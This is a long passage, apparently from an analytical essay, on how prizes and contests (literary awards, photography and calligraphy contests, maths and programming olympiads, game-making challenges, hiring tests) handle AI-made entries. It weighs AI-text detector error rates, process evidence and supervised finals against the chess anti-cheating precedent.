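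Making something with AI can also take effort and judgement. Allen told the US Copyright Office that he had given Midjourney at least 624 prompts before he was satisfied with his picture. Photographers also use a machine to record the image, but they choose what to photograph and which frame to keep. Xia, who wants AI work kept out of ordinary photography categories, agrees that some of it has artistic value.

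The argument works best for contests held to get a product, such as an advertisement or a logo, and for contests that openly test how well people direct the tools. It is weaker for a prize meant to honour someone's writing. Choosing the best of 600 machine-made paragraphs takes a different skill from writing a paragraph, and writers who spent months on their own sentences did not enter to be judged on that skill. There is also a risk, as in correspondence chess, that the tool everyone uses matters more than the person using it.

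This does not answer the complaint about editors. An organiser worried about unequal help could ask entrants to declare human editing too, or give every shortlisted writer an editor.

### Two prizes withdrawn and one upheld

In July 2026, two Chinese organisers withdrew prizes within days of each other. One, in Dongguan in southern China, had given second prize to a piece of calligraphy. People online noticed that its characters were unusually uniform and its punctuation marks were identical, which is very unlikely in handwriting. A staff member said the organisers had confirmed that the work was AI-generated and had removed it from the list of winners.

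The other was a picture of three sanitation workers resting on a bench, which had won first prize in a photography contest in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. Viewers pointed to distorted writing on the uniforms, awkward hands and three similar faces. The local arts federation investigated and found that the picture was AI-generated rather than photographed on location. It withdrew the prize and suspended the event.

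In both cases, the public found faults in the images that the judges had missed. Better generators make fewer of these faults, so an organiser can't count on viewers to spot the next AI-generated entry. Bu Xiting of the China Cultural Industry Association told Li that organisers were responsible for reviewing entries, but that neither human judgement nor ordinary detection tools could identify every AI work. He recommended declarations from entrants and a procedure for handling reports.

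The dispute over the Caine Prize was harder to resolve. Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won in October 2026 with his story "The Blue Fighter". On 11 October, Vauhini Vara reported in The Atlantic that Pangram, a commercial program for detecting AI text, had labelled the story as AI-generated. Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, adds that the only part Pangram did not label this way was an excerpt from another author's poem.

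Vara had other reasons for suspicion, according to BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026). The story contained many metaphors and many sentences that used "but" to contrast two things, both of which she considers common in AI prose. She had also run a 2021 story by Kundizeza through Pangram, which classified it as fully human. She found its tone so different that the two stories could have been by different people. Kundizeza replied that he had written "The Blue Fighter" himself, and that writers can change their style and improve over five years.

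The prize opened a review on the day the article appeared. The reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator examined the metadata of his drafts. They reported up to 27 hours of writing and editing across four Word documents. The work began in April 2025 and ended that June, after considerable communication with the poet who inspired it. The review found no evidence of generative AI, and the board confirmed the award on 11 November.

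These findings support Kundizeza's account, although metadata can show when someone worked on a file but not where the words came from. That is no reason to doubt his answers, since no writer could produce a record that ruled out every kind of help. The review was reasonably thorough, and the prize published its main findings. But the prize's interim director led the review, and the prize had an interest in keeping its winner. An outside panel would have been more convincing, just as FIDE's process is more convincing because it separates investigators from judges.

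### How often the detectors are wrong

AI-text detectors estimate how closely a piece of writing resembles machine writing, whereas chess engines measure how good a move is. The simplest detectors calculate how predictable the words are to a language model and treat very predictable text as suspicious. The detector Pangram uses a neural network trained on human texts and on AI texts generated to resemble them closely, so that it has to learn differences in style instead of subject.

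HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) describes a Stanford University study in which seven early AI detectors wrongly labelled more than 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. These writers tend to use shorter sentences and fewer different words, which makes their text more predictable. Newer detectors are much better. The BBC reports that researchers at the Free University of Brussels found no case in which Pangram or two other tools made this mistake with non-native writers, though the researchers still recommended using a detector's result only as a reason to investigate further.

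Several groups had tested the AI detector Pangram, though mostly not on literary fiction, when Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, said in October that it was "not yet tested". *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and ranked Pangram first, with an overall score of 0.982, and GPTZero second, with 0.909. Another commercial detector, Originality.ai, caught a lot of AI text but also flagged more human text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, and both classified every text correctly.

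A detector that makes no mistakes on 200 human texts could still wrongly flag up to about 1.5% of human writing. At that rate, a contest with 5,000 honest entrants would produce 75 false accusations. A larger test gives a much more precise estimate. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts, and it wrongly labelled one as AI-generated, a rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval 0.0005% to 0.11%).

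When the researchers had language models rewrite abstracts, Pangram also labelled many of the results as fully human, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. The share depended strongly on which model version did the rewriting, so a detector's performance can change whenever a new model comes out.

The table applies these rates to a prize with 5,000 entries. The share of entrants who use AI is an assumption, because nobody knows the real figure.

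| Entrants who used AI | AI entries flagged | AI entries missed | Honest entries flagged (best estimate) | Honest entries flagged (upper end of interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27–37 | 13–23 | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 274–367 | 133–226 | 1 | 5 |
| 30% | 822–1,102 | 398–678 | 1 | 4 |

If 10% of entrants used AI, at least 98% of flagged entries would be AI work, even at the upper end of the interval. If only 1% did, up to one in six flagged entrants could be honest. The flags are good enough for choosing whom to question, but disqualifying everyone flagged would probably punish at least one honest entrant and still leave many AI entries in the contest.

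Detectors may also perform differently on stories than on abstracts. A model that rewrites an abstract starts from a person's text, so its output may be harder to recognise than a story it invents. Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), which collects vendors' claims. However, literary writers use unusual styles on purpose, and nobody has yet published a comparable false-positive rate for them.

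Detectors make more errors when an organiser tries to catch partial use of AI. Pangram and GPTZero both have a middle label for text that mixes human and AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both rarely applied their "AI" label to human essays. When the researchers counted the middle label as AI use too, Pangram made far more mistakes and GPTZero only slightly more. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted the middle label and also accepted less confident results. If Pangram's rate of 0.02% also rose tenfold, it would wrongly flag about ten of 5,000 honest entrants. A ban on AI editing is therefore harder to enforce than a ban on AI writing, and trying to enforce it will lead to more false accusations.

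FIDE's online threshold for cases with no other evidence would wrongly flag about one honest player in 94,000. Pangram's measured false-positive rate is higher, at one in 5,000, but that figure is based on a single error, and the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 900 to one in 200,000. Detectors therefore only partly meet the condition that officials can measure outside help. Their false-positive rate is known only roughly and only for some kinds of text, and the share of cheats they miss changes with each new model.

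Repeated scanning increases the risk of a false flag, as it does in chess. If a detector wrongly flags 0.02% of honest stories, someone who uses it to scan 500 honest prizewinners has about a 10% chance of wrongly flagging at least one, and many people are now scanning winners.

Chance errors at this rate could hardly explain Pangram's results for the Commonwealth prize, though. Critics accused three of the prize's five regional winners in 2026 of using AI, according to Longreads (2026). UnHerd reports that Pangram graded two of the stories as 100% AI-generated and another as 92%. Either some of the writers used AI, or Pangram makes far more mistakes with the kind of story these judges liked than with scientific abstracts. The Commonwealth Foundation said it stood by the shortlisted writers, all of whom had told it they used no AI.

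Older winners can help distinguish between these explanations because they wrote before anyone could have used a language model. Vara told the BBC that Pangram classified every previous Caine winner she had tested as fully human. This is useful evidence that it doesn't flag prizewinning African fiction in general. But a prize has only one winner a year, and even 25 correct results would be compatible with an error rate of 11%.

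### Why a first-time author has no rating

Regan's chess test depends on the player's rating, and a new writer has nothing comparable. UnHerd pointed out with some suspicion that two of the Commonwealth finalists had almost no online presence before the contest, but the prize exists partly to discover unknown writers.

Even an author with ten published books has no equivalent of a chess rating, because prizes and reviews depend on taste and stories have no head-to-head results. An organiser could compare a new story with the author's older ones, as Vara did, but the comparison has no agreed scale or known error rate. Statisticians can also calculate how much chess players' results vary around their ratings, whereas a writer may change style completely to suit a new story. FIDE automatically rejects a complaint based only on someone playing too well for their rating. A literary prize should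 likewise reject complaints based only on a story being too good for a beginner or unlike the author's previous work.

A detector avoids this problem by comparing the text with human writing in general, but it may flag a person whose natural style resembles AI prose every time. Testing three of that writer's stories would not give three independent pieces of evidence. Similarly, an improving chess player with an outdated rating may be flagged repeatedly. Lit Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* complains that people now treat words and sentence structures its author grew up with as signs of AI. Language models learned those habits from human writers.

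### Drafts, camera files and live rounds

Organisers can't watch a novelist at work, but they can ask for evidence of the writing process. Inquirer's *The burden of human authorship in the age of ChatGPT* quotes the rules of a literary competition whose organisers may demand drafts, revision histories and research notes, and may disqualify an entry that lacks "satisfactory evidence of predominantly human authorship". Like FIDE's presumption, this puts the burden of proof on the accused, and here suspicion alone is enough to shift it.

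That is only fair if entrants know beforehand what to keep. Some people write by hand and throw the pages away, or type over the same file for months. The rules should ask entrants to save dated versions from the day the contest opens, and accept other evidence from those who started earlier. This is especially hard for the Caine Prize, because publishers enter stories that may be three years old.

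People can also fake process evidence. A person can copy an AI story by hand, introduce mistakes and correct them, or ask the AI for four increasingly polished drafts. This takes effort, and the faker then has to explain the changes convincingly to an interviewer who has read every version. Asking why a scene moved or a character disappeared is therefore more informative than checking the files alone. Some honest writers will do badly in the interview because people forget why they changed a sentence a year ago.

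Photographers have better evidence. A camera can save a raw file, the unprocessed data from its sensor. This shows that a camera recorded something, but the photographer might have pointed it at an AI image on a good screen. The neighbouring frames therefore matter too, because they show the same scene from slightly different positions or a second later. A contest like the one in Hohhot could request the raw file and these frames from its winners before announcing them. Musicians can supply the separate recordings of each instrument and voice.

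In a live round, officials watch the work being done. This works very well for calligraphy, because a calligrapher can write the same characters again in front of the judges in a few minutes. Singers and violinists can also perform the piece they entered. Their live round tests the same skill as the entry, so the contest closely resembles over-the-board chess.

A two-hour supervised writing round is a poor substitute for a story written over three months. It shows whether finalists can produce decent prose quickly, which is useful if someone is suspected of being unable to write at all. But a slow writer who revises everything twenty times may do badly despite having written a brilliant entry, and a fluent writer who submitted an AI story may do well. If the live round counts towards the prize, the contest becomes one for fast writers, much as a correspondence chess tournament would change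 if its final were rapid chess. The round is better used as one piece of evidence among several, or given a separate prize.

### Checking winners without singling people out

The 2026 disputes were also about who gets checked. Joe Ruzvidzo, a Zimbabwean novelist, called the accusations a "literary stop-and-frisk", and other African writers and publishers said that critics were targeting Black authors. These objections don't show that any particular accusation was false, but if people scan only the writers they already doubt, who has to defend their work will depend on those people's prejudices.

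Chess organisers have a partial remedy in random checks and in searching everyone at the door. A literary prize could similarly scan every shortlisted story before the announcement, using the same detector and threshold, and ask every shortlisted writer for drafts. At Pangram's measured error rate, a prize with a yearly shortlist of five would wrongly flag a writer about once in 1,000 years. The error rate for fiction could be higher, but the prize would have time to question a flagged writer privately. Kundizeza had to answer in public, because The Atlantic contacted Wakatama on a Friday and published that Sunday. A prize also can't punish a magazine for a reckless accusation, as FIDE can punish a player.

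Scanning entries with AI checkers needs the writers' consent. The Commonwealth Foundation did not use AI checkers because its entries were unpublished and it worried about handing original work to an outside company. The Caine Prize will require the writer's consent too, although its stories have already been published and any reader can scan them. It should decide in advance what happens if a writer refuses. It should not treat that writer as guilty, but it could ask for drafts instead.

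No body in literature, art or photography can revoke a title recognised everywhere, as FIDE can. Rules differ even between contests in the same country. In the Philippines, the F. Sionil Jose Young Writers Award has adopted AI verification, De La Salle University's awards require a declaration, and the Palanca awards have no comparable protocol, according to Latasa's *2026 F. Sionil Jose Young Writers Award adopts AI verification policy*. A writer disqualified from one contest could enter another, perhaps under a pen name.

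The Caine Prize may have a partial substitute in its publishers. A first-time author has little reputation to lose, but a magazine that wants to enter stories every year has a reason to ask questions before signing the declaration. Contests that accept entries directly from writers lack this protection, but they could withhold part of the prize money until they have checked the winner's drafts.

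## Applying the precedent to programming, mathematics and professional contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) supervises every entrant in person, which a literary prize can't do. School students under 20 work on three problems a day for two days, with pen and paper and four and a half hours each day. The main programming finals are similar, except that contestants use computers that the organisers supply and cut off from the internet. AI systems now match or beat the best contestants, but a student would still have to evade the supervisors to use one.

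### AI results at supervised finals

| Contest | AI result | Best human result | How AI took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 35 out of 42 (Google DeepMind and OpenAI) | 42 (five students) | Companies tested models privately |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025, heuristic | Second place (OpenAI) | First place | Exhibition entry in the same contest |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | 12 out of 12 problems (OpenAI); 10 (Google) | 11 out of 12 | Remotely, outside the team ranking |
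| IMO 2026 | 42 out of 42 (RedNote and Huawei) | 42 (seven students) | Companies received the problems after the students' exam |
| International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) 2026 | 535.4 out of 600 | 498.27 | Same limits as students, outside their ranking |

The ICPC is a contest for university teams of three, who share one computer for five hours. Teams at its finals may bring a short printed reference document. As in over-the-board chess, they can prepare it with any help they like but must solve the problems themselves. The heuristic final run by AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, sets a problem with no known best answer and ranks programs by how good their answers are. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer, won the ten-hour final in Tokyo, and OpenAI's entry came second.

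In 2025, Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six IMO problems (Epoch AI, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, 2025). A year later, RedNote's model, the lightest in its family, solved all six (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Only seven of the 666 students did the same. GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that an investor gave the problems to four other AI models, which all scored a perfect 42. The IMO can therefore no longer distinguish between the best models, although it still separates the students very well.

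The IOI is the equivalent olympiad for programming. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models that worked under the same time, internet and submission limits as the students at the 2026 event. It was the first system to outscore the best human on a set of IOI problems, and it beat the gold-medal threshold by 174 points.

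No student lost a medal because of this. The IOI's 2025 minutes describe the AI contest as a pilot and mention plans for mirror contests, which would use the same problems without affecting the main scoreboard. According to the IOI's *IC 2026 Feb minutes* (2026), the committee planned to discuss running the next AI competition more formally.

### What companies may claim

The arguments at the IMO have been about publicity and what the AI scores mean. In 2025, OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's proofs. SpaceDaily reports that Google quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as confirming its score. But BGNES's *Humans beat AI in prestigious math competition* reports that Dolinar also cautioned that the organisers could not check how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped the models.

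*IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by one of that year's problem-setters and graders, calls claims that AI proofs were officially graded "misrepresentations at best". Having a few individual graders check a proof is different from putting it through the students' grading process. The post also complains that media coverage of AI displaced coverage of the students.

A company can also make many attempts and submit the best, an objection that appears in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem and its makers can recognise a correct proof, ten attempts give it an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A student gets one attempt in the time allowed. The extra attempts matter less once models solve every problem, but they make earlier scores hard to compare with a student's.

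Companies that test a model privately can also keep quiet about bad results. The IMO, by contrast, publishes the marks even of students who score zero, as *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* notes.

The 2026 arrangements dealt with some of these complaints. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, so nobody could leak a model's answer into the hall. They had to submit solutions within a time limit, and RedNote said the organisers graded them. The ban on human intervention still depended on the companies' honesty. One of these companies, OpenAI, also sponsors the olympiad and gave the 2026 gold medallists a year's subscription to ChatGPT, according to the IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*. An organiser that accepts sponsorship from such a company should agree in advance on what the sponsor may announce and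 when.

AI developers lose nothing by delaying the announcement of their contest results. Ginsburg's paper is dated 2 September 2026, 18 days after the IOI ended. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) was about Xu Qiwen, the student who came first after a poor opening day. RedNote and Huawei, by contrast, announced their IMO scores within days of the closing ceremony.

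The most detailed rules for a separate division come from the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students held in Kazakhstan in August 2026. Each organisation could enter up to three models; the first was free, and most additional ones cost €25,000 each (IOAI, 2026). People could start a model and restart it after a technical failure, but could not correct its answers. Organisations had to declare the tools they used and publish the running costs, which also helped rank models with equal scores. Only models that the jury could test for itself were eligible for awards.

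These rules also limited publicity. IOAI published only percentiles within the AI division, kept comparisons with humans private and gave out the AI certificates away from the main ceremony. However, it gave companies the tasks at the start of the students' round, which is riskier than waiting until afterwards, as the IMO did, and makes supervision of the hall more important.

So far, students have kept entering supervised contests. The ICPC regional contest for north-western Europe had 139 teams from 75 universities on 29 November 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford team takes gold medal in the Northwestern European Regional Programming Contest*. About 400 students travelled to compete, more than a year after an AI system had solved every problem at the world finals. One year's entries aren't enough to tell whether interest is growing.

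### Online coding contests

Most competitive programming takes place at home, on sites that give players a rating. Codeforces, one of the largest, restricted AI in September 2024. Players may use it to translate a problem or complete routine code, but may not ask it for the solution or the idea behind it. AtCoder also bans generative AI from its rated algorithm contests, except for translation.

Neither site can see what a player has open on a second screen. Codeforces compares submissions, which catches people who copy the same solution, and relies on reports from other players. When it finds cheating, it can remove the submissions and recalculate the ratings. AI makes the comparison less useful because two people who ask it for a solution may get programs that look quite different.

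Unlike literary prizes, these sites rate each player, so a version of Regan's chess test is possible. Codeforces also rates its problems so that a player has about an even chance of solving one with the same rating as their own. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1400 has about a 1 in 317 chance of solving a problem rated 2400. The chance of doing this in two separate rounds is about 1 in 100,000, close to FIDE's threshold for online chess.

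As in chess, a small sample can expose only blatant cheating. A round has perhaps six problems, and a cheat who gets help with one slightly difficult problem will look normal. Honest players also improve between rounds, so a player's successes in two rounds are not really independent. If 10,000 players rated 1400 all try a problem rated 2400, about 32 of them should solve it honestly.

Undetected AI use lowers honest players' ratings because Codeforces compares each player's place with the place predicted from the ratings. Suppose 30 accounts with the same rating as an honest player use AI, and all finish ahead of her. Only about 15 would normally do so, so she finishes about 15 places lower than she should. In one round with thousands of players, this lowers her rating very little. The effect also stops once the accounts' ratings have risen, because they are then expected to beat her. The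 lasting damage comes from people who keep opening new accounts.

Solving times provide clearer evidence of distortion. Advent of Code, a yearly series of programming puzzles, used to rank participants worldwide by how quickly they solved each one. In December 2024, some of the leading times were too short for anyone to have read the puzzle. The contest's creator removed the worldwide ranking the next year, citing stress and people who ignored the spirit of the contest, but he did not single out AI.

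AtCoder has treated its heuristic contests differently, allowing AI agents to compete openly. In December 2025, an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI finished first in a field of about 800. Someone with a similar agent could have entered it under their own name in a contest that banned AI, and would probably have won.

Kaggle hosts contests in which entrants build programs that make predictions from data. Its usual rules allow AI assistants and automated tools, so it doesn't have to look for them. It forbids multiple accounts and the private sharing of code between teams, and scores the final entries on data that the entrants have not seen. This suits the companies that pay for many of the contests, since they want accurate predictions. But Kaggle also ranks people and awards them medals and titles, including Grandmaster, and these become a weaker measure of a person's skill as the tools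 do more of the work. Correspondence chess has the same problem, though Kaggle has fewer ties because its scoring is finer.

A site that wants to keep a title for humans can hold qualifiers online and the final in person. Someone who cheats in the qualifiers may still take an honest player's place in the final, but is unlikely to win it. The ratings of players who never reach the final will have to depend largely on trust that they didn't cheat.

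### The Australian STEM Video Game Challenge

In November 2026, organizers announced that two contests for people who make games at home could not continue. One was for Australian schoolchildren and the other for adults who write games for old Atari machines.

By its own account, the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge ran for 12 years and had more than 16,000 student participations. Teams of up to four made a game on a set theme and wrote a design document about it. The prize was a hoodie decorated with artwork from the game.

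Cathy Zemaitis of the Australian Council for Educational Research, which ran the student game development challenge, said generative AI was "making it harder to judge what students made themselves" and moving the programme away from its purpose. Parrish (2026), in *Student Game Development Competition Shut Down Because Kids Kept Submitting AI Slop*, quotes her and a parent whose son had entered for several years. The parent wrote that the son and his friends met regularly to work on their games, and that losing the contest felt to him like losing part of his identity.

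The Australian STEM Video Game Challenge's 2026 rules, given in *The challenge*, let teams use AI to find bugs and to write small pieces of code within larger sections they wrote themselves. Teams had to explain any AI use in the design document, preferably with screenshots. Judges could read the code but, under the rules, relied on students to say where it came from. According to PC Gamer's *Educational game dev program cancelled*, some entries were made entirely with AI.

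Live questioning of the finalists could have helped and would have taken fairly little time. Under the 2026 rules, the top five entries in each of four categories and the top ten in the fifth went to the final, a total of 30 teams. Two experts could have spent half an hour on a video call with each team, asking how the code worked and having the students change something while they watched. That would have taken 30 hours of experts' time.

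Questioning the finalists would not have solved the problem in the first round, where volunteers scored every entry and wrote feedback on it. Commsroom's *Students 'scale' the challenges for video game design competition* (2021) reports that nearly 2,800 students entered that year. If they worked in teams of three, the organisers would have had to question more than 900 teams to check everyone. Games made by AI might also have kept some honest teams out of the final.

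An AI division would have given those games a category to compete in, but only if students admitted how they had made them. A child can learn a lot by directing an AI, but the division would have done little for the programme's purpose of teaching children to design and program a game. If many children had stopped designing and programming their own games, better detection of AI use would have protected the prizes but would not have restored that learning.

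### The Atari Homebrew Awards

The Atari Homebrew Awards had honoured amateur games for old consoles since 2019. On 23 November, James, who presents the online show ZeroPage Homebrew, announced that the ninth edition would not take place. *Atari Homebrew Awards Canceled Over Torrent Of AI Games* (Gach, 2026) quotes his statement: "I saw no path forward." Some developers had been releasing several games a week with AI's help. *'I Saw No Path Forward'* (McFerran, 2026) reports James as saying that developers could now create full games without writing any code.

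James wanted to reward only games that people had coded, but he could not find a workable rule, as Rétrologie's *Atari Homebrew Awards suspendus face aux jeux faits par IA* ("Atari Homebrew Awards suspended over AI-made games") explains. A total ban would have excluded talented programmers who had used AI for a tedious job such as entering data. Admitting every game would have made those coded by hand over months compete with those made in days. A partial limit would have required him to know how much AI each developer had used, and some refused to tell him even when he asked several times.

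After a broadcast about AI, he learned that most of the developers used it in some way. He considered detection programs unreliable and feared that people's own judgements would lead to false accusations and witch hunts (ケシノ, 2026, *ゲーム開発におけるAIの線引きなどが壁に*, "Where to draw the line on AI in game development proves an obstacle").

These awards could not easily have put AI-written games in a separate division, because nobody can reliably tell how much of a game's code an AI wrote. A new division would otherwise have been a natural step, since the awards had grown from 10 categories to 31, partly by splitting existing ones. In 2021, for example, James separated original Atari 2600 games from ports, which are versions of games from other machines (ZeroPage Homebrew, 2023, *Atari Homebrew Awards History + FAQ*). That split was practical because anyone can recognise a port by looking at it. James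 also did not want to spend time on "giving awards to the output of large language models", in the words of the headline of Chalk (2026), *AI kills another coding competition*.

Requiring developers to apply and describe their use of AI might have helped more. The awards had no entry process, and James considered every game released during the year, so he had to chase developers for information. With an application process, he could leave out anyone who refused to provide it. He could then ask the nominees to show earlier versions of their code and explain them in a call. With three nominees in each of 31 categories and half an hour per nominee, this would take about 47 hours, which is a lot for one volunteer, though merging some categories would reduce it.

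James would still have to decide how much AI was too much. He could adapt the Realm Awards' rule for writers, so that a tool may point out a bug but the programmer has to fix it. Since most developers already use AI, the human categories might be small, at least at first. James hopes to bring the awards back when things have settled down, so Rétrologie is right to call them suspended.

### When the organiser wants a product

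Architectural competitions, like logo contests, exist to choose a product. A city that wants a new library has no more reason to forbid AI than drawing software, and a ban copied from chess could leave the public with a worse building for 50 years.

The city needs to know that the winning firm can finish the job, because drawings that impress a jury may be impossible to build. It should therefore check the firm's qualifications and ask its architects to defend the design in person. These questions test whether the firm understands the building, whereas a suspected cheat is questioned to find out whether they worked alone.

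A client may also have a legal reason to ask about AI. In the United States, copyright does not protect AI-generated material without enough human authorship. A company that runs a logo contest may therefore find it harder to stop others from copying a winning design that AI generated, though trademark law can help. For this reason, entrants should have to declare AI-generated parts even when the rules allow them.

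Innovation prizes can often ignore the method because they pay for a result that anyone can check. In 2009, Netflix paid $1 million to a team that had improved the accuracy of its film recommendations by 10%. It tested the entries on ratings it had kept secret, and this test worked however a team had written its program. Organisers have to guard the test data, much as chess arbiters guard the playing hall, because an entrant who has seen the data can make a poor program look good.

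AI can flood these contests with proposals, as it can flood writing prizes with stories. If a jury needs an hour for each proposal and receives 2,000 instead of 200, the organiser must either accept careless reading or find ten times as many jurors. The organiser can instead ask everyone for a two-page outline first and invite only a few entrants to develop theirs further.

### When the organiser wants an employee

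Suppose one candidate for a programming job scores 60 on a test without AI and 90 with it, while another scores 75 without and 80 with it. If the job involves using AI every day, the employer should probably hire the first candidate, although a test that bans AI would favour the second.

The scores with AI are useful only if they reflect the candidates' own contribution. On an easy test, the AI may get nearly everyone close to full marks, leaving the employer as unable to distinguish between candidates as the judges of a correspondence chess final full of draws are to distinguish between players. A harder task would help, as would asking candidates to find hidden mistakes in an AI-written program, which is also closer to the job.

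In 2025, Meta began testing coding interviews in which candidates could use an AI assistant, while Google's chief executive said the company would bring back at least one in-person interview. An employer can do both, using a supervised interview to see whether a candidate understands the basics and a separate exercise to see how well they work with AI.

A take-home test that bans AI is the worst option. It favours candidates who ignore the ban, and the employer may not find out until after hiring them. The consequences are also more serious than in most contests. An applicant wrongly suspected of using AI may be rejected without ever learning why, whereas a wrongly accused chess player can usually appeal.

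### Which contests meet the five conditions

| Type of contest | Tests a performance? | Can officials observe it? | Can they measure outside help? | Does one body control titles and penalties? | Does the audience care that a human did it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised olympiads and finals | Yes | Yes | Rarely needed | Within each contest | Yes |
| Online rated contests | Yes | No | Only blatant use | Only on each site | Yes, especially other players |
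| Games made at home | Yes | Only in a live round | Poorly | No | Yes |
| Design and innovation contests | No | Rarely needed | Rarely needed | No | Usually not |
| Hiring tests | Yes, perhaps with AI | In person | Poorly at home | No | Only if it affects the job |

Supervised finals fit the chess precedent best. They lack a body as powerful as FIDE, since a student banned from one olympiad could enter another, but good supervision makes this less important. Students also have only a few years to compete, and a disgraced student could lose a university place.

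Online contests meet the same conditions as online chess, but less well, because each round produces few decisions to analyse. Games made at home are even harder to check. The organisers and entrants clearly cared who had made the games, and both contests got into trouble because they had no good way to find out. Design and innovation contests fail the first condition, so their organisers have little reason to copy the chess rules.

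### An example: a student coding contest

Suppose a charity runs a contest in which 200 teams of three students make games at home over ten weeks. The charity has A$20,000 and 200 hours of volunteer judging. Last year, several winning teams could not explain their own code. The charity can hold a supervised final, open a division that permits AI, or close the contest.

A supervised final has to test something close to the original work. The charity could give each team an offline computer with the team's game on it and three hours to add two new features announced that morning. Judges would then ask each student about the code. Students should not bring their own laptops, because some AI models can run offline. Only the final would decide the prizes. The home entry would qualify a team for the final, so relying on AI at home would gain a team no more than a place there.

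The charity also has to decide how many teams to invite. Assuming the teams are independent, if AI did most of the work in 40% of the top entries, inviting ten teams gives about a 99% chance that at least three can do the work themselves. If AI did most of the work in 80% of them, the chance falls to 32%, and the charity would have to invite 30 teams to raise it to 96%.

Thirty teams of three, each with a mentor, make 120 people. Bringing them to one city at A$500 a head would cost A$60,000, three times the budget. Three regional finals in school computer rooms would cost A$10,200, about half the budget. That covers day trips at A$60 a head (A$7,200) and four supervisors at each site, paid A$250 each (A$3,000).

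An AI division would take judging time. If two volunteers spend 20 minutes each on every game, the existing 200 entries take about 133 volunteer hours. The remaining 67 hours are enough for 100 more games, so the charity could open an AI division if it limited entries. But the division would not help the charity tell which entrants in the human division were honest. It therefore makes sense alongside the supervised final, not in place of it, and only if the charity also wants to teach students to work with AI.

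Closing the contest would save the whole budget and spare the volunteers from judging games that the students hadn't really made. It would also take the project away from 600 students, including those who did the work themselves. On these figures, the charity should hold the regional finals. If it could not find the schools or supervisors, it could drop the prizes and invite every team to show its game to the others. Students would then have less reason to cheat, and they could still spend ten weeks making a game with their friends.
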